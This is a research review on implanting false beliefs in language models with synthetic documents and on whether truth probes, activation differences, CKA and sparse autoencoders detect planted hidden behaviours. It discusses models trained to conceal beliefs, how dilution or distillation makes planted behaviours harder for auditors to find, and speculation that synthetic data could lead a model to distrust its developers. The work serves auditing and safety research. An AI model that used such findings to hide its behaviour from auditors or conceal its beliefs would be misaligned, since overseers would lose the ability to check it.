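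The fitting data can't show whether the probe tracks what is true or what the model takes to be true, because the model already knows most ordinary facts and the two nearly always coincide. SDF separates them by implanting false beliefs, so Slocum and colleagues treat a high probe error rate on implanted claims as a sign of genuine belief. If a generator accidentally repeats one mistake throughout a pretraining corpus, a truth probe on the resulting model may well classify that mistake as true too.

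However, the false system prompt also inverted the probe's readings, even though it changed no weights, and models that had only the prompt often abandoned the claim under pressure. The probe may therefore track what the model is treating as true at the moment rather than a lasting belief. Slocum and colleagues repeated the test after telling the models that their recent training had included something false and that they should rely on common sense. This reduced inversion more in the prompted models than in the SDF models. A reading that persists after such an instruction is better evidence of belief than a reading taken without one.

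### A stricter probe

A falsehood can resemble ordinary facts along one direction and still differ from them along another. To look for such a difference, Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in a single copy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and left another 20 facts untouched. They fitted a probe at layer 15 on questions about 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every fact. The implanted true facts are a control, because without them a probe could succeed just by recognising anything learned from generated documents.

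These probes caught most of the false facts and missed the most plausible ones:

| Type of claim | Example | Standard probe, 70B model | Stricter probe, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | An uprising against Assad failed in December 2024 | Mostly inverted | Missed all |
| Event before that date | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Mostly inverted | Missed 3 of 5 |
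| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Mostly inverted | Caught |
| Egregious falsehood | Cakes bake at 450°F | Inverted less often | Caught |

The misses on later events are unsurprising, because the model had no information about them except the implanted documents, so nothing in its activations could mark the claims as false. The misses on the three earlier events are more informative, because the original training data contradicted the false claims and the probe still could not distinguish them from true ones.

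The two columns of results differ in more than the probe. The stricter test used a smaller model with 40 implanted facts, trained on about 1.6 million generated documents with no web pages mixed in, to save computation. This training data was much narrower than usual, which may have left stronger traces for the probe to find.

### Disbelief or style

A probe that separates the cake claim from true facts shows that the model represents them differently, but that difference may not reflect disbelief. To find out what the stricter probe detected, Slocum and colleagues fitted a similar probe to all 60 facts and compared its direction with the decoder directions of an SAE. They then read the passages that activated the 20 latents most strongly aligned with the probe, positively or negatively.

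Some latents were ones you would expect a truth probe to align with. One that responds to false statements about geography and history scored −0.36, and one for conspiracy theories scored −0.29, where a negative score means alignment with "false". But a latent for impossible hypotheticals, such as going round the moon at a snail's pace, also scored −0.26. Among the latents with positive scores, one for statistical normality scored 0.34, and one for cautious or traditional choices scored 0.31.

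The "normality" latents probably reflect how the documents were written. The generated documents contain words expressing surprise much more often than web text does, because a generator asked to write about baking cakes at 450°F tends to present the temperature as an unexpected discovery. The probe may have learned to classify surprising claims as false. If so, it would flag the cake claim even if the model believed it, and would miss a falsehood that the documents presented as routine.

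One limit of this analysis is that the SAE was trained on the ordinary Instruct model, so its dictionary may fit the finetuned model less well. The researchers also measured only how the directions line up. They didn't run the obvious next test, which would be to remove the "normality" component and see whether the probe still works.

### Whether models represent "syntheticness"

Slocum and colleagues also refitted the stricter probe without the 20 implanted true facts, so that it could use either falsity or any sign that a fact had come from generated documents. This probe caught more of the false events dated before the training cutoff, although it still often classified two of them as true. The model's activations therefore seem to carry some trace of how the model acquired a fact.

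It is less clear that the trace comes from the text being synthetic. The implanted facts came from generated text, but the model also learned them last, and the researchers cite earlier evidence that activations linearly encode how recently a model learned something. To separate these explanations, a researcher could take facts new to a model, describe half in human-written documents and half in generated ones, and train on both in random order. If a probe could then predict from a plain statement of a new fact which kind of document it came from, recency would not explain the result.

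Models can also recognise generated text without discounting it. When asked, the original Llama 3.3 70B rated the documents for most claims as very likely model-written, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. Replacing the fictional people and institutions in the documents with real ones, or removing them, made no difference. When Slocum and colleagues opened each document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, only the egregious beliefs weakened. Models trained on chats with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true did not come to believe them.

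Developers have begun to add generated stories about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining data. Some alignment researchers have speculated that this could have a more serious effect, making the assistant formed in later training distrust its developers. The model might represent these stories differently from real documents, and the assistant might use that difference to infer that its developers fabricated some of what it learned about the world.

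Critics reply that no experiment shows this, and that the apparent credibility of sources mattered little in SDF. They argue that a model would have to understand the purpose of the stories during pretraining or recall them in detail afterwards. Even then, the stories might not stand out, since corpora contain generated text for many other purposes, and developers could label the stories as synthetic. The main counterargument is that pretraining of this kind has used about 11 billion tokens of generated text, some 550 times as many as SDF uses for one claim. The probe results make it plausible that a model retains some trace of where its facts came from, but they are no reason to think that it would reason about that trace or resent it.

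### Effects on unrelated statements

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on a research forum, tests whether implanting one falsehood in two small Llama 3 models disturbs a truth probe's readings on other statements. The post fits the probe to statements about Spanish–English translation and applies it to 40 obviously true or false statements, such as the claim that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*.

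In the original 8-billion-parameter model, the probe gave true statements an average probability of 0.90 and false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. Finetuning on the cake documents reduced the gap to 0.78, and finetuning on documents claiming that arithmetic depends on location reduced it to 0.67. Refitting the probe did not restore the gap. Finetuning on travel-booking dialogues or ordinary assistant conversations did not change it.

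One of the post's controls is evidence against its conclusion that false facts in particular make truth harder to separate from falsehood. Training on mathematics problems, which involved no implanted falsehoods, reduced the gap in average probability between true and false statements by 0.13, close to the average reduction of 0.15 for the three false claims. Unfamiliar text of any kind may have this effect. The post doesn't include a control with generated documents about true facts, which would help settle this. A smaller gap also doesn't mean that the probe makes many more mistakes, since averages of 0.70 for true statements and 0.03 for false ones are still far apart.

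The refitted probes had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the originals, so the truth direction had turned by less than 37 degrees. An old probe would probably still work on such a model for clear-cut statements, though its probabilities would need recalibrating.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found a related side effect in the outputs of 25 models, each finetuned on one false claim. They asked the models whether things were real or fictional. The average probability of "real" for invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, rose from under 1% to 34%. The models still classified most famous fictions, such as Hogwarts, as fictional and still gave real things a high probability of being real. Training on confident accounts of things that don't exist seems to make a model more likely to classify other unfamiliar things as real.

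### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted to avoid finetuning a new model for every claim. They trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on generated documents about roughly a thousand facts, placing each document's fact in a special tag in the prompt. They intended the model to then believe any new claim that appeared in the tag. In a separate series of runs, they measured how often the model answered simple questions in line with an unfamiliar false claim without citing the prompt. This share rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

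A model could learn to play along in this way without believing anything, so the researchers also examined its activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates what words an intermediate activation is pushing the model towards. For layer $\ell$, it applies a fitted matrix $J_\ell$ and then the model's own final steps:

$$\text{word scores} = U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation and $U$ holds the output vectors of all the tokens. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. These are the average counts at the point where the model has just read the tag:

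| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on a single claim | That same claim | 0.006 |
| SDF on a single claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |

The lens was fitted to the original model, so low counts might only mean that it no longer fit the trained models. Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model, and the results hardly changed, which rules out this simplest kind of tool failure. Gupte and colleagues made the same comparison of frozen and refitted tools with SAEs.

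This result doesn't show that the readout measures belief. When false statements appeared in the system prompt without the tag, the count still fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The models may have become more trusting of anything in the prompt. Training may also have made words of doubt less likely whatever the model believed, because an editing step had removed hedging from the training documents. Across 80 claims, the readout at this stage of training had almost no correlation (0.03) with how often the model kept to a claim after two rebuttals.

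The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt. This brought the model close to ordinary SDF on some tests. But the reward was nearly the same as their behavioural measure of belief, so they warn that the model may have learned to stop citing the prompt without believing the claim any more. The falsity readout became more informative after this stage, and the model was less likely to stick to claims with a higher count on it (correlation −0.37).

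### How to establish what a model believes

Researchers who build lie detectors would like to implant a belief, get the model to deny it, and use the denial as a known example of a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that synthetic document finetuning (SDF) alone does not make this possible, because researchers still have to check that the model holds the belief, using the same methods as for a model without finetuning. They treat a model as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behavior, and that can vary with context.

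After training on the inverse-cube law of gravity, one model in *Believe It or Not* used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A probe reading from one of these situations would be weak evidence about the other, and it is not obvious which of the model's answers would count as the lie.

Confirming an implanted belief with a truth probe and then using the model to test that probe is circular, because the test will tend to succeed whatever the probe measures. Behaviour is a more independent check, but it stops working when a model has also been trained to conceal the belief. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts. A model that denies the cake claim when asked but sets a smart oven to 450°F would be a much better example of concealment than one that only gives inconsistent answers,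 although it might still be playing a role.

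## Detection tests: whether tools find behaviours planted with synthetic data

Researchers don't know every hidden behaviour an ordinary language model might have, so they can't measure how many a detection tool misses. Instead, they train models to have a known behaviour, called model organisms, and check whether the tool finds it. These include the models with implanted beliefs, as well as models trained to withhold a secret word or to keep returning to a particular subject. Researchers usually plant the behaviour with model-written text, so these tests also provide evidence about how such text affects a model's internals.

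Training on synthetic documents can change a model's activations in ways that have little to do with the planted behaviour. If a model trains on 40,000 documents that teach a belief about cakes, its activations may shift slightly towards cakes whatever the input, and a tool that detects this shift will score well. A model that learned the same belief from a few pages in a huge corpus might lack the shift, so the tool could miss the belief.

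### Subtracting one model from another

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports such traces in 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty have a false belief implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The rest were trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, play a game in which they hide a word, or prefer cats after subliminal learning.

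The researchers ran each organism and the model it started from on the same 10,000 passages of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the finetuned model's, then averaged over the passages:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \left[h_j^{\text{finetuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right]$$

Here $j$ is the token's position and $N$ is the number of passages. Suppose two passages give activations of (2, 0) and (0, 1) in the original model, and (2.3, 0.4) and (0.3, 1.4) in the finetuned model. The difference is (0.3, 0.4) for both passages, because the subtraction removes what the two models represent in the same way.

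The researchers used two methods to translate the difference into words. The logit lens applies the model's final steps to the difference, like the Jacobian lens but without the fitted matrix. Patchscope, which worked better, uses a prompt that repeats a few words, as in "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The researchers replaced the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the difference and recorded the words the model predicted next. At the most informative position, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the subject of the finetuning, depending on the model and the type of organism. For one model with false beliefs about cakes, the top token was "Culinary".

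The researchers also used the difference as a steering vector, at the highest strength that still gave coherent text. When they asked the steered cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began describing a "Cake Baking Method".

An agent based on GPT-5 then received these results and had to work out what the finetuning had been for. Another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. For the SDF models, a grade of 2 required identifying the general topic, and higher grades required identifying specific false claims. A control agent saw only ordinary answers to the same prompts. Both agents could also ask the original and finetuned models a limited number of questions.

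| Agent | Questions allowed | Organisms with grade 2 or more | Organisms with grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that asked nothing but had the activation differences therefore did much better than one that could ask 50 questions.

### Why the trace appears, and how to weaken it

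The researchers attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document concerns the same subject, a constant shift towards that subject lowers the training loss on all of them. To test this, they reset the finetuned model's activations along $\bar\delta$ to the original model's values. This made the finetuning documents harder to predict in all three models they tried, and ordinary web text easier to predict in two of them, as expected if the shift helps only with the finetuning documents. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much that resetting its activations along almost any direction did some harm.

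The researchers normally used 40,000 generated documents for each false claim, as Slocum and colleagues did. They kept these documents and added web pages, and even 4,000 pages weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 pages, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 for any model. With 80,000, steering had little more effect than in models without a trace. Some relevant words still appeared in a Qwen model at every ratio of web pages to generated documents.

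Adding web pages also weakened the implanted belief, which the researchers measured with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison of the true and false accounts. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 pages were enough to remove the trace, but they also weakened the belief. The Qwen and Gemma models lost much less of the belief, so they are better evidence that a trace can fade while the belief remains. Using fewer generated documents weakened both the trace and the belief in Qwen.

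The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible, provided that the model still learns the intended behaviour.

### The same behaviour from seven kinds of training

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour is about equally strong. They built 61 models from two small ones, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and planted one of three harmless behaviours in each. Each model believed eight falsehoods about baking cakes, favoured Italian food, or mentioned submarines whenever military topics came up.

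They used three kinds of training data: SDF documents, chat transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour, and pairs of answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers used each kind of data alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data, which gave six methods, all applied after the model's normal training. A seventh, more realistic method put the behaviour into the normal DPO stage, where fewer than 2.5% of roughly 378,000 pairs demonstrated it.

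A behaviour that a model shows more often may be easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until each behaviour was about equally frequent across training methods. On relevant prompts, the OLMo models gave false cake advice in 23–31% of answers, favoured Italian food in 9–15% and mentioned submarines in 75–81%. Each behaviour appeared in at most 1% of answers to unrelated prompts. The researchers excluded the submarine models trained on SDF documents from the main results, because another model could often guess the OLMo versions' behaviour from their ordinary answers.

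The study compared four tools, all based on activation differences: steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. For steering and the oracles, a model that was not told the planted behaviour guessed it from the tool's output. For the two lenses, a judge that was told the behaviour counted the relevant words.

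The table gives results for OLMo models with the submarine behaviour. The last column is the average probability that the logit lens gave to relevant words at the final layer.

| Training | Answers mentioning submarines | Probability of relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, within normal training | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO afterwards, diluted | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO afterwards, undiluted | 74.9% | 20.8% |
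| Transcripts afterwards, diluted | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts afterwards, undiluted | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The probability of relevant words varied by a factor of 20, although the models mentioned submarines about equally often. Which method was easiest to detect depended on the behaviour, the tool and the base model. But planting the behaviour within normal training nearly always gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for steering and the oracles.

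Shuffling the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake models. Most of these were hard to read in every version, so their scores had little room to vary.

Szablewski and colleagues left SAEs out of their main results because they found so little signal. They ran an SAE fitted to the original Gemma model on 12 of the trained models and checked the labels of the latents whose activity had increased most. On general prompts, only one model scored above the noise floor, an estimate of how high a score could be by chance. On prompts about military matters, all five submarine models did, but an auditor would have to know to ask about that subject. The researchers didn't refit the SAE to the trained models, so it may have failed on general prompts because it no longer matched them, because the labels were poor, or because there was no trace to find.

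### Rewritten and fully generated training data

For most of the submarine models, Szablewski and colleagues took prompts and answers from existing datasets and had a model rewrite the preferred answers to mention submarines. They then trained five more OLMo models on data that a model had generated from scratch, including the prompts. These models were generally harder to interpret. The added difficulty varied widely between training methods and changed how the methods ranked, so an auditor could not apply a standard correction.

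Five models that share one behaviour and one base model are weak evidence. The paper is also inconsistent about how general the result is. Its main text reports the gap for every model and tool, but a figure caption describes it as a general pattern for the logit lens and steering.

The strength of the behaviour probably doesn't explain the gap. Two of the five models mentioned submarines more often than their counterparts, which should have made them easier to detect. But the amount of training differed. Undiluted DPO, for example, needed 672 generated pairs to produce the behaviour, compared with 368 rewritten ones. Szablewski and colleagues did not identify which property of the data was responsible.

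This is closer to a comparison of rephrased text with freely generated text. It does not compare synthetic with human text, because a model had rewritten the preferred answers in the "external" data too. The result suggests that whether text is rephrased or freely generated can affect a model's internals even when the model's behaviour hardly changes.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) seem to report the opposite. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and found that those trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. However, they compared two formats rather than two sources of text, and they did not match the strength of the behaviour across training methods.

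Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 student models on chat answers from teachers with a planted behaviour. Each student came from a different model family than its teacher, to avoid subliminal learning, and showed the behaviour about as often as its teacher did. Using the activation oracles, the investigating model identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on directly trained models, but in only 16.3% on students of such models. The figure was 5.6% for students whose teachers had learned the behaviour through DPO.

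The researchers suggest that data written to plant a behaviour has an unnatural style that leaves a trace, whereas a teacher expresses the behaviour within its ordinary answers. But distilled behaviours were often easy to detect when the teacher had merely followed an instruction in the prompt, perhaps because some of the students also showed the behaviour in unrelated answers. Still, a model trained on another model's answers could acquire an unwanted behaviour that is harder to detect than those in the usual test cases.

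### The disagreement over dilution

According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, diluting the finetuning data with even a little unrelated text weakens the traces. Szablewski and colleagues added much more unrelated text and got mixed results. In eight comparisons of diluted and undiluted OLMo models, dilution substantially lowered the activation oracles' accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and hardly changed it in four. Among the distilled students, dilution lowered accuracy by an average of 17.4 percentage points when the teacher had learned from transcripts, but raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from SDF documents.

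Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tool, since the earlier researchers did not use activation oracles. Both groups used the logit lens, and with it Szablewski and colleagues also found that dilution tended to lower the scores, at least where the scores exceeded the noise floor. In the submarine models, dilution reduced the probability of relevant words from 68.7% to 16.2% after training on transcripts, and from 20.8% to 9.5% after DPO. Their steering results were too sparse to settle the question.

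The two groups also held different things constant. The earlier researchers fixed the number of generated documents and let the belief weaken, so some of the fading may reflect a weaker belief. Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour about equally strong, which sometimes required more intensive training. For the Italian-food behaviour in OLMo, they trained the diluted SDF model on about 576 generated documents, and the undiluted one on 224 with half the learning rate. The extra training may have restored some of the trace that dilution removed. Their comparison is more useful for judging how well a tool detects a behaviour of a given strength, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dilution.

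The amount of training data may matter even more. The OLMo models trained with SDF used only about 200 to 1,000 documents, compared with 40,000 in the earlier experiments. That may have been too few to create a strong constant shift towards the subject, which would leave little for dilution to remove. DPO may also produce a smaller shift, because both answers in a pair usually concern the same subject.

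*How to train your model organism* (2026) advises against adding chat data arbitrarily, for a different reason. It argues that developers of model organisms pay too little attention to collateral damage. It compares two models that show the same car-buying behaviour at similar rates but differ greatly in general chat ability. It recommends using DPO instead of finetuning on examples, then merging the new weights partway back towards the original ones. Such damage could also distort a detection test, since a tool might detect the damage instead of the planted behaviour.

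### Broad corpora and the missing reference model

A pretraining corpus of rephrased pages and generated textbooks covers thousands of subjects. If overfitting to one subject causes the traces, training on such a corpus should not produce a strong shift towards any one subject. The results for broader finetuning in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* support this. The researchers found no clear trace of chat training when they compared three chat models with their base versions. Models adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images had faint traces, which the agent could still use in some cases. The texts in a generated corpus might also share a style across many subjects, and neither group of researchers tested whether that leaves a constant shift.

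The successful tests also depended heavily on subtracting a reference model. When Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the submarine models' final-layer activations without this subtraction, relevant words received less than 0.002% of the probability in every case. Activation oracles also did better with a reference model when there was a detectable signal.

The reference model doesn't have to be the immediate predecessor of the model being tested. In the earlier experiments, the agent did about equally well when the reference was the base model from before chat training, even though the difference then included the effects of chat training. But the narrow finetuning in those experiments was strong and came last. If a developer uses generated text throughout pretraining, there is no earlier checkpoint without it. A separately pretrained model would be a poor substitute, since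 its activations would probably be arranged differently even without the generated text. A crosscoder could compare the two models without direct subtraction, but it can misclassify shared features as new.

Developers have better options when they add the generated text in mid-training, a later stage that uses selected data. They can save a checkpoint beforehand as the reference, or subtract a matched control trained on human text. Szablewski and colleagues tried a similar comparison, using a model that had gone through the normal DPO stage without the planted behaviour. Steering and the oracles often gave roughly the same results as with the shared ancestor, but the logit lens results differed widely, so an auditor relying on the logit lens could reach a different conclusion depending on which reference model was available.

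## Measurements of released models: similarity scores and transferred tools

Outside auditors rarely have the reference model they would choose, but many developers publish several checkpoints of one model, such as the base model and a later chat version. Anyone can run the same text through both and compare the activations, or test a tool fitted to one on the other. These models are much larger than those in most controlled experiments, and their training data is more realistic. But two checkpoints differ in many ways besides the amount of synthetic text in their training data.

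### What CKA measures

The usual score for such comparisons is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. A researcher runs $n$ texts through two models and records one activation per text from a chosen layer of each. The activations form the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. After subtracting each column's average,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The two models can have activations of different lengths. An equivalent method is to make a table for each model of the dot products between every pair of texts, and then take the cosine similarity of the two tables. The score is therefore high when both models treat the same texts as alike.

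In this example, an original model and three successors each represent four texts with two numbers:

| Text | Original | Successor A | Successor B | Successor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| False statement | (−2, 0) | (0, −4) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Formal passage | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Casual passage | (0, −1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −2) |
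| CKA with the original | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

For successor C, $Y^\top X$ has two nonzero entries, both 4, so the numerator is 32. Each factor in the denominator is $\sqrt{8^2+2^2}=\sqrt{68}$, which gives 32/68, or 0.47.

Suppose a probe for the original model classifies text as true when the first number is positive. Successor A has a perfect CKA score because its activations are the original ones rotated by 90 degrees and doubled, and CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling. But on A, the probe gives both true and false statements a score of 0 and classifies casual passages as true. An SAE would fail too, because its dictionary consists of fixed directions. On successor C, which has the lowest CKA score, the probe still classifies both statements correctly.

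Successor B no longer distinguishes formal from casual text at all, but its similarity score is still 0.97 because that distinction accounted for only a fifth of the original variance. Many concepts that a safety monitor looks for are rare in ordinary text and probably account for far less of the variance.

CKA ignores rotation, which is reasonable for testing whether two unrelated models represent the same distinctions, since their axes are arbitrary. But this makes it the wrong test of whether a probe or SAE can be reused unchanged. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) lists further faults that earlier work found. The score can approach its maximum simply because there are few texts relative to the number of dimensions, and similarities among the texts can inflate it.

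### Mid-training and reinforcement learning

Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used CKA to track changes in models' representations during mid-training and reinforcement learning. They gave open base models about 27 billion tokens of mid-training, mostly to improve mathematics, code and science. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers to problems and training makes better answers more likely.

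The CKA measurements cover three models with about 8 billion parameters each: IBM's Granite-3.3, Meta's Llama 3.1, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, which uses a mechanism called Mamba in place of most attention layers. Every checkpoint processed the same 200 passages from Wikipedia, 200 from a web corpus and 200 school mathematics problems. The table compares each base model with its mid-trained version.

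| Model | CKA on mathematics problems | CKA on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.63 at the final layer | 0.89 at the final layer |
| Nemotron-H | 0.41 at layer 48, 0.75 at the final layer | 0.93 at the final layer (Wikipedia) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.78 at its lowest | 0.71 at layer 29 (web text) |

In Granite and Nemotron-H, mid-training changed the representation of mathematics more than that of general text, as one would expect from the training data. In Llama, however, the representation of ordinary web pages changed most. Runwal and colleagues suggest that the differences come from what each model was pretrained on, but they could not check this because they did not know the composition of the pretraining corpora.

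Reinforcement learning barely changed the representations as measured by CKA. The lowest score between the mid-trained and final checkpoints, at any layer and on any of the three kinds of text, was 0.9993. CKA alone cannot rule out a large rotation, but one is unlikely because reinforcement learning moved Granite's weights by only about 0.03% of their overall norm, compared with 17.5% for mid-training. A probe fitted after mid-training therefore has a good chance of still working after reinforcement learning, though the study did not include any probes.

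A model's behaviour can change a lot even when the score is this high. During reinforcement learning, Llama's accuracy on a set of held-out mathematics problems rose from 43% to 65%, while CKA never fell below 0.9996. The measurement also averages activations over all the tokens in a passage, so it could miss a change confined to a few of them.

The CKA scores may also be too high because they were computed from only 200 passages, while the activations have thousands of dimensions. Runwal and colleagues found the scores very stable across random subsets, but that doesn't rule out bias. The low scores after mid-training are therefore more informative than the high ones after reinforcement learning, where the tiny weight changes are better evidence that the representations stayed similar.

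Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output. In this case, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a checker scored them. The model's representations barely changed, whereas those of Pythia and Gemma changed much more over five generations of self-consuming training. The learning rate for reinforcement learning was a hundredth of the one used in mid-training, a penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, and the checker filtered out errors that a self-consuming model would have learned. Whether a model wrote its own training text is therefore, alone, a poor predictor of how far its activations will drift.

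### Whether the synthetic text was responsible

Much of the mid-training data was written by models, including several collections of worked solutions in mathematics, code and science, and conversations generated by GPT-4. The rest was mainly web pages, mathematical web text and code repositories. The solutions and conversations made up about 41 billion of the 786 billion available tokens (5%), but this is not their share of the training mix, because Runwal and colleagues chose how heavily to sample each source. They classify sources by subject and type, not by whether a person or a model wrote them.

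No version of the experiment isolates the effect of the synthetic text. The closest comparison adds science reasoning to a mix of mathematics and code, but both mixes contain generated solutions. In Granite, the two mixes changed the weights by nearly the same amount (17.7% and 17.5%), but the cosine similarity between the changes was only 0.52. In Nemotron-H it was 0.62. The choice of data thus seems to affect the direction of the change more than its size. Without a second run on an identical mix, though, it is hard to say how much of the difference in direction comes from the order of the data.

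The fall to 0.63 is therefore an effect of mid-training as a whole. Human-written solutions of the same length might have caused a similar fall, because preparing to write a long derivation could itself change the final layer. Granite's median answer to a test problem grew from 120 tokens before mid-training to 2,254 after it.

### One architecture, four synthetic sources

Dubey, Bouadi and colleagues (2026) controlled training much more closely in *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?*, though their models read databases instead of prose. A shop's database, for example, might have one table of customers and another of orders, with each order linked to a customer. The models learn to fill in hidden cells. Dubey and colleagues compared four copies of a 19-million-parameter model with identical starting weights. All four trained for the same amount of computation,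 but each used 1,000 artificial databases from a different generator.

On real databases, any two copies had a CKA between 0.81 and 0.94 in the early layers and between 0.41 and 0.82 in the late layers. These scores were computed from about 20,000 cells and only 256 dimensions, so the small-sample bias should affect them much less. The choice of generator seems to matter mostly in later layers, which is also where Gupte, Cai and colleagues found the most drift in Gemma. But there was only one copy per generator, and none was trained on real databases, so we can't tell from this comparison whether synthetic data as such has this effect.

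The study is more useful as evidence that CKA can miss differences in what models rely on. Dubey and colleagues scrambled the links between tables in a real database and measured how much worse each copy became at filling in cells. Error rose by 84% for the copy trained on data from a generator called RelDiff and by 3–6% for the other three, about as much as for an untrained model. Only the RelDiff copy had learned to rely on the links. Yet its late layers had the two highest CKA scores in the study, 0.82 and 0.81, with two copies that hardly used the links. Two copies that ignored the links, trained on data from the generators PluRel and RDB-PFN, scored only 0.71 with each other.

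Linear probes did no better at revealing the difference. Probes for properties such as which table a cell came from were almost perfect even on an untrained model, because the information was already in the input and the residual stream carried it. Interventions did separate the copies. On one prediction task, scrambling the links lowered the RelDiff copy's score from 0.87 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, and left the PluRel copy's at 0.65.

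The likely explanation is that links between rows were more useful for prediction in some generators' databases than in others. In RelDiff's databases, knowing the linked row let a simple predictor explain 7 percentage points more of the variance in hidden cells. The gain was about 1 point in PluRel's databases, and there was almost no gain in RDB-PFN's. This resembles the experiment with invented biographies, where a model attached facts to a person's name only when it had no easier way to predict them from the text. The four sets of databases also differed in other ways, such as how varied they were, so establishing the cause would require removing the predictive value of the links from one generator's output and retraining.

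### Similar representations, different answers

The database models all had the same architecture. Usama and Chang compared 14 language models from different developers, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They split each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

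The paper concludes that the models read a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently. The claim about reasoning goes further than the evidence. Late layers prepare the next token, so the models' different vocabularies and answer formats could lower the score even if the reasoning were the same. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers and does not reconcile the two figures.

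Other results support the narrower point that similar representations need not lead to similar answers. Pairs of models had a higher CKA on problems they answered differently (0.951) than on problems they answered the same way (0.906). Except in mathematics, their representations also tended to be more alike on problems that most models got wrong. When Usama and Chang removed the directions that best predicted correctness, only 1.5–5.5% of answers changed, depending on which problems they used.

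Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. The shared design of transformers and the use of the same input text are enough to produce a high score. Heap and colleagues found something similar with SAEs, which can score well on a model with random weights. A CKA of 0.86 between a model trained on natural text and one trained on synthetic text would therefore mean little without an untrained pair for comparison.

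One of the 14 models was Phi-3.5-Mini, from a Microsoft family known for training on synthetic text. If such text had a strong and general effect on representations, Phi's might differ noticeably from those of the other models. The main results are averages over all 91 pairs of models, so they can't show whether Phi differs. Even if it did, its architecture or its filtered web data could explain the difference equally well.

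Usama and Chang expect interpretability findings about early layers to carry over between models more often than findings about late layers. They did not test this by transferring an interpretability tool from one model to another.

### Moving an SAE to another model

Two 2024 posts by Connor Kissane and colleagues are the usual references on moving SAEs between base models and their chat versions. In *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, they found that this usually works. The other post found that SAEs depend heavily on the text used to fit them. An SAE fitted to ordinary pretraining text poorly represented the direction that makes a chat model refuse requests. The two findings are compatible. Chat training may leave most directions unchanged, while an SAE fitted to text with few refusals is unlikely to learn a separate latent for refusal.

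Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, changed Gemma-2-2B without any new training text. They set half of the weights in its attention and MLP layers to zero, choosing those that contributed least to typical activations. They then compared an SAE trained on the intact model with a new one trained on the pruned model.

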